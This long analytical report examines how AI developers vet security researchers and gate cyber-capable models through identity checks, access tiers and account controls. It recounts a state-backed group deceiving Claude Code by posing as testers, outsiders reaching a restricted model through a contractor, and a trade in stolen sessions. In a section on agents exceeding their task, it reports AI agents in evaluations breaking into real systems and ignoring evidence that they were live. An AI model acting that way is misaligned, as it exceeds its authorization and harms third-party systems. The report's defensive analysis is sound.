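Most evidence of good faith comes after approval, so a developer could ask users to agree to disclosure terms before they get access. They would agree to report any new flaw in someone else's product to whoever can fix it, to keep the details private until a fix or a deadline, and to sell only to buyers who pass the flaw on to the vendor. Anyone who broke these terms would lose access. The researcher who sold her exploit would then have violated an agreement, even if she had broken no law.

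The terms would need exceptions. The hospital's hired tester has usually promised to keep her findings confidential, so if she discovers a flaw in the login product itself, she may need her client's consent before she tells the vendor. A duty to report everything would also overwhelm maintainers with trivial bugs, so it would make sense to limit the duty to flaws the user has confirmed and to require an agreed pace for large batches, as Anthropic does for itself.

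Enforcement is harder. A developer that keeps records of its model's work may know that the model found a flaw, and could ask a month later whether the vendor has heard about it. Hashes could allow this check while exposing less about the flaw. Anthropic's dashboard lists a hash for each finding, a short fingerprint computed from the details that doesn't reveal them. Once the details are public, anyone can check that they match. A researcher could similarly give the developer a hash on the day she finds a flaw, and the vendor's acknowledgment later. This would prove that she had reported the flaw, but she could still have sold it as well.

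Who receives the reports is just as important, as China's experience suggests. Rules that took effect in September 2021 require makers of network products to report flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them, usually long before a fix exists. Researchers may not share unpublished flaws with foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's maker. The rules also require vendors to fix the flaws, which is their official purpose.

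But in 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, that the ministry shares the vulnerability reports with an arm of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, which runs hacking operations. Microsoft had suggested in 2022 that the rules probably explained why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. The timing fits, but Microsoft did not trace particular attacks to particular reports.

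The rules also seem to have led to a penalty for ordinary coordinated disclosure. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately told the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used software component. Apache was the right organization to tell because it maintains Log4j. According to Chinese press reports, the ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the government.

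An AI developer that required its users to send it every new flaw they found would build a collection that thieves and intelligence agencies would want. So would a government that required developers to send it the flaws. A safer rule would have users send the details to the vendor, or to an independent coordinator if the vendor doesn't respond, and give the developer only proof that the report exists. The developer of a hosted model can't avoid the risk completely, because the logs it keeps for monitoring may already contain the flaws.

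Developers can also err by keeping findings among too few people. Anthropic at first required the organizations in Project Glasswing, its program that gives selected defenders an advanced model, to keep their findings inside the program. In May 2026 it let them share findings with outsiders such as regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, provided they followed responsible disclosure standards (Quartz, 2026). Members of Congress had complained that the secrecy could hold back other defenders, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*.

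## Verifying who a researcher is

Good faith is hard to judge in advance, so developers rely heavily on the applicant's identity. Before loosening their cyber safeguards, Anthropic and OpenAI ask individuals for government identity documents and companies for proof that they exist.

### Identity, existence, competence and purpose

A developer may want to verify an applicant's identity, the existence of her organization, her competence at security work, or the honesty of her purpose. A passport and a live photo are good evidence of identity, a company register shows whether a business exists, and an examination can test competence, but no document shows that a person's purpose is honest. An honest security tester at a hospital and a colleague who plans to sell what he finds could both present a genuine passport, proof of a genuine employer and a professional certificate that is difficult to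 earn.

The other evidence is still indirectly relevant to an applicant's purpose, because people who have given their real names have more to lose if they misuse the access. But this deterrent is weakest for the most dangerous applicants, such as an intelligence officer whose government will protect him or a criminal using someone else's passport.

### The evidence Anthropic asks for

For its basic level of cyber access, Anthropic asks an individual for a photo ID, sometimes a selfie, and a description of the work. Organizations that want help with penetration testing and exploits must provide more. An established testing firm can qualify with a single strong credential, while a smaller firm without one must combine several weaker ones. The left-hand column of the table below lists the main items, and the assessments in the other columns are inferences.

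| Evidence | What it establishes | Who lacks it | How someone could fake or borrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo ID and selfie | The applicant matches a valid document | People with expired, temporary or purely digital documents | Forge a document, or pay a real person to apply |
| Business registration | A legal entity of that name exists | Freelancers and informal research groups | Register a shell company |
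| Certification, such as OSCP or GPEN | The holder passed an exam in attack techniques | Self-taught researchers, and those who can't afford the exam | List a certified tester who does none of the work |
| CVE credit | The firm or person reported a flaw that entered a public catalog | Beginners, and testers whose clients keep findings secret | Find an easy flaw in an obscure program, or buy someone else's finding |
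| Full FIRST membership | An international association of incident response teams accepted the team | Most small firms | Take over a member's accounts |
| CREST or CHECK accreditation | An outside body assessed the firm's testing | New firms, and firms outside the schemes' main markets | Buy an accredited firm, or get a job at one |
| Redacted test report | The firm probably carried out a test | New firms, and firms whose clients refuse | Invent a report, or reuse another firm's |

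CREST is an industry body that accredits testing firms, and CHECK is the British government's scheme for firms that test its systems. CVE is the standard public catalog of known software flaws, and each entry can credit the people who found the flaw.

Anthropic requires applicants to have their physical identity document in hand and does not accept photocopies, screenshots or mobile IDs, according to *Identity verification on Claude*. This makes casual forgery harder, but it does little against someone who pays a real person to pass the check and then takes over the account. Anthropic also reported in August 2025 that AI models were powering services that supply criminals with synthetic identities.

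Business registration is weak evidence on its own because forming a company is cheap and quick in many countries. Anthropic therefore requires a small testing firm without a strong credential to have been registered for at least a year. The firm must also have public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted report, redacted contract document or client reference from the past 12 months. These requirements would stop someone who formed a company last week to get access, but a patient criminal group could meet the age requirement by buying a dormant company.

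The list of strong credentials includes FIRST membership, CREST accreditation and a recent CVE credit in the firm's own name, but the CVE credit is much easier to get than the other two. A skilled hostile group could find a minor flaw in a little-used program, report it properly and have its credit within weeks. Anthropic warns that the listed evidence doesn't guarantee approval, so a reviewer might ask for more. But skilled attackers also have evidence of competence, so an exam that screens out incompetent applicants still leaves the hostile ones who could do the most with an unrestricted model.

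Redacted test reports are hard to check because they omit the client's name, so a reviewer can't call the client. A client reference is better because it gives the reviewer someone to call, although an accomplice could pose as the client.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up at the source, such as a public registry or the certificate issuer's page, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence must also match the person or organization applying. These rules make it hard to use an edited certificate or a stranger's, but they don't help when the rightful holder cooperates in the deception.

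Only one item on the list directly concerns the system owner's permission. In-house and government red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This is a promise about future tests, and Anthropic doesn't ask to see each approval.

### OpenAI's checks and promises

OpenAI publishes less about the evidence it wants. It may ask organizations about their security capabilities, planned defensive work and other "verification or trust information", and it says it also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. That last criterion could favor a maintainer of important software over an unknown freelancer, but applicants can't tell in advance how much it counts.

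OpenAI's check on individuals includes a government ID, bank-style identity screening, and signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Like Anthropic, OpenAI uses the company Persona to verify identity documents. Individuals can apply only for the lower of OpenAI's two main access levels, and they must be at least 18, which excludes the minors who take part in bug bounties.

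US government entities are the one case in which an organization's identity is enough to qualify it for access. OpenAI has said it will approve every verified federal, state, local or tribal government entity in the United States for the lower level. This is reasonable for an access level meant for defense, because these entities are very unlikely to be fronts for ransomware gangs. However, OpenAI is trusting each entity to choose its users well.

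OpenAI relies more openly on legal promises. Its terms require a business applicant to warrant that its answers are true "in all respects" and to tell OpenAI if they change. The applicant may use the access only for authorized defensive work by its own staff, and may not share or sell it without OpenAI's written consent. If someone uses the applicant's credentials in breach of these terms and a third party suffers harm, the applicant must cover what OpenAI owes as a result, and the usual limits on the applicant's liability don't apply.

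These terms give an honest company with money a strong reason to supervise its staff. They also make lying on the form a breach of contract, so it carries some risk, unlike a false claim typed into a chat window. But a shell company has no assets to lose, and OpenAI is unlikely to collect damages from a foreign intelligence service.

### Ten thousand applicants

How well a check works depends on its accuracy and on how many of the applicants are hostile. In an invented example, 10,000 people apply, 100 of them hostile, and the check rejects 95% of the hostile applicants and 10% of the honest ones.

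| | Hostile | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Admitted | 5 | 8,910 | 8,915 |
| Turned away | 95 | 990 | 1,085 |

The check reduces the share of hostile people from one in 100 among applicants to about one in 1,800 among approved users. It also turns away roughly ten honest people for each hostile one, so a developer would be wrong to treat a rejected applicant as a suspect.

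When hostile applicants are rarer, the check rejects more honest people for each hostile one it stops. If only 10 of the 10,000 applicants were hostile, the same check would reject 999 honest people to stop nine or ten hostile ones.

The five hostile applicants who get in are also unlikely to be typical, because a well-funded group with a real company and real employees may pass a check that an amateur with a badly edited passport fails. A check that stops 95% of hostile applicants could therefore stop much less than 95% of the harm.

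Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. If every rejected applicant tried once more and each decision were independent of the last, another 891 honest applicants and about five more hostile ones would get in, leaving 99 honest applicants without access. Real decisions are not independent, because an honest applicant who lacks a valid passport will fail again for the same reason, while a forger can produce a better forgery.

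Developers thus have some reason to keep quiet about why they reject people. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a failed verification or give details about the checks behind it. Anthropic invites rejected applicants to come back with stronger evidence and publishes what counts as strong. Anthropic's approach is fairer to honest applicants. It also helps dishonest ones, though probably not much, since a determined group could guess without being told that a security certificate is useful.

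### Cobalt Strike

Makers of attack tools vetted their customers long before AI developers did. Cobalt Strike, developed in 2012, lets red teams control the machines they have broken into and imitate a real intruder. Fortra, which bought it in 2020, vets buyers and requires them to obey usage restrictions and export controls. Even so, criminals and government hackers used it widely.

Criminals mostly didn't need to fool the people doing the vetting. According to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023), they stole older versions of a security tool and made "cracked" copies, which run without a valid license. Microsoft linked the ransomware associated with these copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organizations in more than 19 countries. Microsoft also says one copy helped attackers take over more than 80% of the computer system of Ireland's public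 health service in 2021. Groups acting in the interests of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran have used cracked copies too.

In March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a threat-sharing group for healthcare organizations, to disrupt servers that criminals were using with cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. In July 2024 Europol announced the takedown of nearly 600 more servers, and the wider operation also seized over 200 domains, as SecurityWeek reported. Fortra said the number of unauthorized copies in use fell by 80% over the two years to early 2025 (The Record, *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*).

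A fall that large is probably at least partly real, because the takedowns targeted these copies. But the figure comes from the product's owner, and it counts copies rather than attacks. Some criminals may have hidden their servers better or changed tools. The DFIR Report's *From a Single Click* (2025) describes intruders who kept access to a network for almost two months using both Cobalt Strike and Brute Ratel, a competing product for red teams. A count of Cobalt Strike copies would not include a criminal who had switched completely to Brute Ratel.

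The cracked copies are a stronger warning for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Users of a hosted model get no copy to crack, so outsiders need to use somebody's account or steal the model.

### Spies posing as security testers

In 2025, the group behind the GTG-1002 espionage campaign also deceived an AI model by claiming to be security professionals. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It broke into a handful of them, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and believes the Chinese state sponsors the group.

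The operators told the model that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was taking part in defensive testing. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people made the main decisions, such as when to start exploiting a flaw and which data to take.

Nobody at Anthropic had vetted the fake security firm in this case. The operators made their claim to the model, which had no means of checking it. The case is good evidence against trusting what users type about themselves. Critics of gated access could also cite it as one in which a fake firm got through, but it is weak evidence of how the same group would have fared with a reviewer who wanted a registration number and a client reference.

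A state-backed group could probably satisfy that reviewer eventually. It could set up a real testing company, hire certified staff who know nothing of its purpose, and do honest work for a year. This would take time and money, and the group could lose the whole investment the first time it misused the account. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts over ten days as it identified them, but an attacker loses much less from a ban when a replacement account needs only an email address and a payment card.

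Anthropic detected the group through its sustained activity, and here too identity played little part. At its peak, the operation sent several requests per second. An approved testing firm might legitimately work at that speed, so approving the group could even have delayed its discovery.

### Getting in through someone else's access

Outsiders may reach a restricted model without applying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (April 21, 2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview, which was then available only to organizations in Project Glasswing. The group reportedly gained access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release.

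*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how the group gained access to the model. One member already had some access through working for an Anthropic contractor. The group then guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

Bloomberg's main claim is probably true. It relied on one unnamed person, but SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that this person supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic did not deny the report. It said it was investigating a claim of unauthorized access through a vendor's systems, and it does not appear to have published the result. Later notices add little. For example, CAL-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity center, repeats Reuters' reporting.

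The claim that the group did not use the model for cyberattacks is less certain, since it comes from the same unnamed person. David Lindner, Contrast Security's security chief, told Fortune that if a random online forum had got in, then China had too. That is a guess, with no published evidence to support it.

Lindner's other point, that a leak was bound to happen, is more persuasive. About 40 companies had official access, which probably meant thousands of people. Anthropic had chosen the companies carefully, but it could hardly have vetted every employee and contractor. The same applies to any approved testing firm, so Anthropic requires firms that want help with exploits to attest that they run background checks on their staff.

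Accounts are also for sale. Chavanne (2026), in *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert*, describes a study by the identity company Okta, which found sellers offering AI access at 70% to 90% below the normal price. Many of these sellers start with malware that copies session tokens from a victim's browser. These tokens keep a user signed in, so a thief who replays one can skip the login page and any second authentication step. Okta examined data from 5,871 infected computers and found thousands of tokens that had not expired. That count is as of August 2, 2026, the day someone released the data on Telegram, according to Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* (2026).

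Most of those tokens are not specific to AI. For Google, Microsoft and Amazon, Okta counted tokens for general sign-in systems that also give access to email and other services.

Other resellers create accounts in bulk to collect free credits, then route customers' requests through those accounts. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* found that one such service, Poison Claude, had nearly 900 active users. Buyers need not worry much about bans because some sellers replace blocked accounts for free, according to an interview with Google's chief threat analyst recounted in 龙's Chinese-language *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*. Part of this trade directly supports attacks. Pogorelec's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reported on an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen AI keys and is sold on criminal forums.

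These reports concern AI accounts in general. Accounts approved for cyber work should be harder to get, because a reseller can automate a thousand free-trial registrations but can't easily produce a passport and matching face for each one. Stealing an approved account is more realistic. OpenAI requires individual members to sign in with a physical security key, so a phished password alone isn't enough to get in, but a key used only at login may not protect a session that is already open.

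Some evidence suggests that restrictions on the strongest models have held. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only one to involve the more capable Fable or Mythos classes was an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another on its answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

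This is encouraging but weak evidence. The stronger models were available for only part of the period, and the report can include only misuse that Anthropic noticed. Fable's record also isn't evidence about vetting, since ordinary customers can use it.

### The price of being verified

Verification requires honest applicants to give up some privacy. Persona collects and holds their ID and selfie. Anthropic says it does not copy the images to its own systems, though its staff can view them when they need to, for example to review an appeal. It also says it won't train models on the data, or share it beyond its fraud prevention partners unless a valid legal process requires it.

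That exception is more worrying for security researchers than for most people. The records connect a real name and face with an interest in breaking into things. A thief would want them, and so would a government embarrassed by a researcher's report. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the check turns the selfie into a template of the face's geometry, which a person can't change the way she could a stolen password. The article also reports that the venture firm Founders Fund has invested in both Persona and Anthropic, and that Discord dropped Persona as its age checker in 2026 after users objected. Some researchers will stay away because of the shared investor, though it doesn't show that anyone has mishandled data.

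Many researchers publish their findings under a handle because their employer would disapprove or a vendor has threatened to sue. Anthropic wants the name on the evidence to match the name it verifies, so a researcher with fifty CVE credits under a handle must either reveal that the handle is hers or apply without citing the credits, which are her best evidence of good faith. If she leaves them out, she can still get basic access with only her ID and a description of her work.

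A developer could reduce this problem by letting the researcher prove that she controls the handle, for example by posting a code on her public bug bounty profile, but the developer would still learn who she is. A third party that already knows her, such as the bounty platform that pays her, could instead vouch for her record without passing on the handle.

Other applicants lack the right documents. Anthropic accepts physical IDs from most countries but not expired ones or temporary papers, which may be all that a refugee has. OpenAI says its program isn't available in every region. Its general identity check for organizations has had similar limits since 2025. *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* (Gülen, 2025) reported that the check accepted only IDs from countries where OpenAI offers its API, and that each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. The 90-day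 limit makes it harder to get many shell companies approved with one passport, but it could also delay a consultant who works for several small clients.

Applicants with good documents can also fail. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Alenezi described himself as a certified bug bounty hunter whose ID check kept failing and restarting. Another user wrote in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* that Anthropic had approved him instantly, and that he had then passed Persona's check for OpenAI, but OpenAI found him ineligible. Support staff told him they could do nothing.

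Forum complaints can't show how often this happens, because people whose applications succeed rarely post about it, and outsiders can't check the stories. But OpenAI has admitted that a technical fault in its verification process caused some approved individuals to lose access. It apologized and asked them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. One of them wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that he had used his access for more than a month and that the new check had found him ineligible.

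People in countries under sanctions, or where developers don't offer their models, may be unable to apply, and sometimes they can't find out whether they're eligible. In a forum thread called *Organization Verification Policy*, someone asked whether a Russian passport disqualifies its holder from OpenAI's organization check even if she lives elsewhere, and someone complained in a reply that Persona publishes very little about which countries it supports. Excluding some places may be legally necessary, and some hostile groups do work from them, but exclusion also shuts out people there who defend hospitals.

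Exclusion also sends customers to resellers. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT through accounts registered abroad, although both developers ban use in China. *Код вне доступа* (Белый, 2026) reports that buyers in Russia overpay for accounts that may not work. A Russian hospital administrator who bought one would at best get an account with the ordinary safeguards still in place, and a reseller that forwarded her questions could read about every flaw she was trying to fix.

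## Access tiers and their conditions

Applicants who pass these checks get an access tier, which loosens only some safeguards and only for certain kinds of work. They accept conditions that apply for as long as they use it.

### From hand-picked partners to application forms

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. By mid-April its members included large banks and security companies, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). That month Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organizations through Project Glasswing. It also opened its Cyber Verification Program, which at first had a single level of access and excluded Mythos. In August OpenAI divided its own program into Daybreak Blue, mainly for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for offensive work. Google followed on September 2 with Fairwind, which had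 more than 650 partners at launch, according to Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026). In October Anthropic replaced its single level with three tiers and added its Mythos models to all of them. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its fourth cyber model of the year, to a few approved Red customers, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026).

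In April, defenders could use a Mythos model only if Anthropic had chosen their employer. Since October, bug bounty hunters with a passport and a paid account have been able to apply for access.

### What each tier unlocks

The table gives the terms in force in late November 2026. A seat is a place for one approved user.

| Tier | What it unlocks | Who may apply | Seats | What the developer bans throughout |
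|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older general models, for work such as malware analysis and incident response | Adults and organizations | No published limit | Malicious use; work without authorization or beyond it; sharing or selling access |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on the newest general models; GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval | Organizations | No published limit | Same as Blue |
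| Anthropic Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, and checking whether reported flaws are real | Individuals and organizations | No default limit; one for an individual | Mass destruction of data or devices; denial-of-service attacks; physical damage; extortion; election interference; any request with stated malicious intent |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Penetration testing, red teaming, and writing exploits and attack tools | Organizations | 75 | Same as Defense |
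| Anthropic Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical infrastructure; research into the most severe techniques | Organizations | 25 | Same as Defense |
| Google Fairwind | Early access to new models; models with cyber guardrails removed; the code-repair agent CodeMender | Governments, infrastructure operators, large technology platforms and other selected organizations | No published limit, but only internal security teams | Any purpose except defense and academic research; sharing or selling access |

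Daybreak Blue gives its members less than it did in August, when it removed the system-level safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading general model. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and on those models Blue members get the same safeguards as everyone else. On three slightly older models, including GPT-6 Astra, Blue loosens the safeguards only for people who work in an organization with Red approval.

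OpenAI's reason is probably that the newer models are more dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed below the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. Astra reached it, according to The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026). Some members may have more access than the published terms promise. Shao reported that OpenAI was extending early tests of Astra through Blue to more organizations and individual researchers. An independent researcher outside those tests must choose between a strong model with ordinary safeguards and an older one with looser safeguards.

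Anthropic's three access tiers differ in the kind of work they allow. All three include the same models, up to Claude Mythos 5.2, so an individual with Defense Access can analyze malware with the same model that a large red team uses to write exploits. This is more generous to individuals than OpenAI's arrangement, provided their work counts as defensive.

The bans that Anthropic applies in every tier mostly concern harms and purposes. Its rules for ordinary Fable 5 users also prohibit techniques that red teams sometimes need, such as bypassing antivirus software. Once Anthropic knows who a user is, it can focus less on the technique and more on the result. However, every tier prohibits help with denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic, even for legitimate purposes such as testing how much traffic a hospital's login page can handle.

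Google's members get new models before the public. They received Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, and Google opened it to everyone on October 13, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Cornelißen, 2026). Some members then got its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, on October 28, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced its general release on November 10. Google also offered government agencies, financial institutions and infrastructure operators in Japan early access to a cyber version of Carbon, according to Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools*.

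Each head start lasted 13 days, which is long enough to scan a large program for flaws but often too short to fix them, since vendors resolved only a third of Project Zero's 2026 reports within 30 days. The more lasting advantage is access to the version of Argon with its cyber guardrails removed. *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google gave this version only to Fairwind members and its own staff.

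Individuals cannot apply to Fairwind. Organizations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google DeepMind checks their security history and their "record of ethical operations". A freelance researcher or volunteer maintainer would need to get access through an employer in the program.

### OpenAI's completion-rate test

Developers can loosen the restrictions on a model by removing the classifiers around it or by changing its training. OpenAI compared the two approaches in an August 2026 test of higher-risk requests. The full results also include GPT-5.5-Cyber, an older model that OpenAI trained for security work.

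| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Retraining thus accounts for nearly all of the difference. Training can evidently reduce refusals, but OpenAI did not get it right the first time, since researchers had complained that the older cyber model kept refusing them.

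One of the sample requests OpenAI published asks for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts cookies saved by Chrome. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Such programs are used both by red teams and by the thieves who supply the trade in stolen AI sessions, and the request contains no claim of authorization or legitimate purpose. When a model complies with requests like this, protection against misuse comes almost entirely from deciding who may use it and monitoring what they do.

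GPT-5.6 Sol refused 98% of these requests by itself, so the result shows little about how well the system-level safeguards work. The safeguards seem to have stopped about a quarter of the remaining 2%, but the numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. Running GPT-5.6-Cyber with the standard safeguards on would be a better test, since that model would otherwise answer nearly everything. OpenAI did not report such a run.

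The test also measures willingness, not skill. A model can comply with a request for an exploit and produce one that doesn't work. OpenAI's own results are mixed, although *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026) reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat OpenAI's other models at every task. It was better at turning known flaws into working exploits on one benchmark. On a harder one, GPT-5.6 Sol did best within the standard limit on the number of steps. Sol also scored higher at finding and reporting flaws, apparently because the cyber model sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. A defender who mostly needs good bug reports may be better off with Sol, the general model.

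OpenAI judged the answers itself and did not publish the number of requests, so small differences in the results are not very reliable. The gap between 2% and 95% is much too large to come from a few badly chosen requests, although a set with more everyday security work would have given Blue a better score.

### Controls on approved accounts

Developers restrict how members sign in because approved accounts are worth stealing. On September 1, OpenAI began requiring individual Daybreak members to use a hardware security key. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard for these keys, argues in *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* that they make hijacked accounts harder and more expensive to resell.

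Hardware keys suit people better than programs, because security teams often run automated scans with nobody present to touch a key. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* points out that requiring a key for automated use could cause outages, while exempting some requests leaves session theft possible.

Programs usually identify themselves with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. A thief who copies one can use it until it expires or someone cancels it. For Defense Access, Anthropic currently accepts only API keys that expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it will accept none. Organizations with the higher tiers already have to turn API keys off. Anthropic recommends having a program prove which service it is running as and receive a temporary credential. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*,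 OpenAI by default accepts automated requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses the customer has registered. A stolen key would therefore not work from the thief's own machine.

Seat limits address the risk of access spreading inside an approved organization, which may have happened when a contractor's access helped outsiders reach Mythos Preview. Anthropic limits its two higher tiers to people on the team named in the application. On its developer platform, every administrator takes up a seat, even those who never use the model. If an organization exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose cyber access until it removes someone. This gives organizations a good reason to keep their lists current, but an administrator's mistake could cut off a red team during a test.

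After OpenAI approves an organization, Daybreak stays off until an administrator turns it on for particular people or projects. People who use it in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, also have to turn it on before making a request. The rest of the staff keep the ordinary safeguards. A request may therefore be refused only because someone used the wrong project or forgot to turn Daybreak on. OpenAI suggests that new customers check their setup by asking for a harmless demonstration, on their own machine, of a known flaw in the web software React.

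Retaining data lets a developer notice misuse that no single request would reveal, and Anthropic requires it for nearly everyone in its program. Anthropic has so far excluded most customers of Amazon's Bedrock service because Bedrock doesn't yet let human reviewers examine automated warnings. But the retained data may include details of unfixed software flaws and clients' secrets. Under its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards scheme, Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control, and OpenAI has a similar arrangement. This would reduce the damage from a break-in at the developer, provided the automated checks still catch misuse.

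### Work for clients

Anthropic at first approves members only for internal use, so that an approved company cannot pass its access on to clients Anthropic has not verified. Internal use means work on a member's own systems, but it also covers independent bug bounty research. Security work for customers needs a separate approval for each service or product.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes direct access as the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can try to steer the model toward harm, whereas a customer who receives only a patch or an alert cannot do this. In a managed service, the approved firm's staff use the model and review the results before the customer sees them. Anthropic also accepts defensive products that run the model in the background for a fixed task, but not yet products that let customers write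 their own prompts.

Limiting customers to finished results is a sensible compromise, but some results, such as a list of flaws, are also useful to attackers. Anthropic's scanning product, Claude Security, is intended for code the customer owns, but open-source code is easy to copy.

Daybreak members may test a system they don't own if they have explicit authorization, but OpenAI limits their use of Daybreak to internal work, which it says excludes "externally offered security services". A penetration testing firm that tests hospitals for a fee has the hospitals' authorization but is also selling a service. It would probably have to use the separate Daybreak Partner Program, to which OpenAI directs companies with outward-facing work.

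### Withdrawal of access

The final control is withdrawal of access, which is largely at the developer's discretion. Anthropic may narrow or end a member's access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI says no purchase or contract guarantees access, and in August it offered no retries or appeals after a failed verification. Broad discretion over suspensions is reasonable because a developer needs to be able to stop an attack immediately. The lack of an appeal afterward is harder to justify, especially since OpenAI has already removed some individuals' access because of its own mistake.

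### Agents that exceed their task

The controls above target people who misuse a model, but a model with fewer safeguards can also do harm when an honest user leaves it running unattended. Trained refusals and classifiers sometimes stop an agent from attacking the wrong machine, and a tier that loosens them removes some of that protection. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry added risks from "misuse or misalignment", where misalignment includes a model acting against its users' intentions.

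In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The models had been told at the start that their surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic found that they seemed to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet.

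An agent used to test a hospital's security could make the same kind of mistake when it reaches the billing contractor's server. A model trained to refuse less is also less likely to stop there.

Network isolation is the best remedy. OpenAI advises members to run security work away from production systems and the open internet, to specify which systems and actions they have authorized, and to test the isolation regularly. It also encourages them to use a Codex mode in which risky actions get a separate review before the agent carries them out. This is good advice, but people in a hurry often ignore such advice. Anthropic requires organizations applying for its two higher tiers to attest that they control outbound network traffic, but it doesn't ask this of Defense Access applicants.

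According to Riley, Google uses separate monitors that watch Argon's reasoning and actions and can stop it if it goes beyond what the user intended. This can catch mistakes that a firewall would miss, such as deleting records on a server the agent is allowed to reach. But it depends on another AI system correctly judging what the user wanted.

Alex Goller of Illumio, which sells network segmentation, told Poireault that enforcement "lives in your infrastructure, not in the model". That view favors his company's product, but he is right about honest users.

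### Three applicants under Anthropic's rules

A bug bounty hunter, a four-person testing firm and a power company's red team would reach different limits in Anthropic's program.

The bug bounty hunter works alone and looks for flaws in companies that invite outside reports, including the hospital. As an individual, she can apply only for Defense Access. She needs a paid account and has to pass the basic identity check. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. If she is approved and has an individual subscription, her access begins automatically. On the cheapest individual subscription, she has to pay separately for her use of Mythos.

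Anthropic counts her independent bounty work as internal use, so she doesn't need another approval for it. She can ask the model to help confirm the flaw she suspects in the hospital's login page. Developing a polished exploit requires Red Team Access, but the line between confirming a flaw and developing an exploit is unclear, because the usual way to confirm a flaw is to exploit it. A short demonstration that opens one test record would probably be acceptable, but not a program that opens the page, evades the security software and moves on to the pharmacy system.

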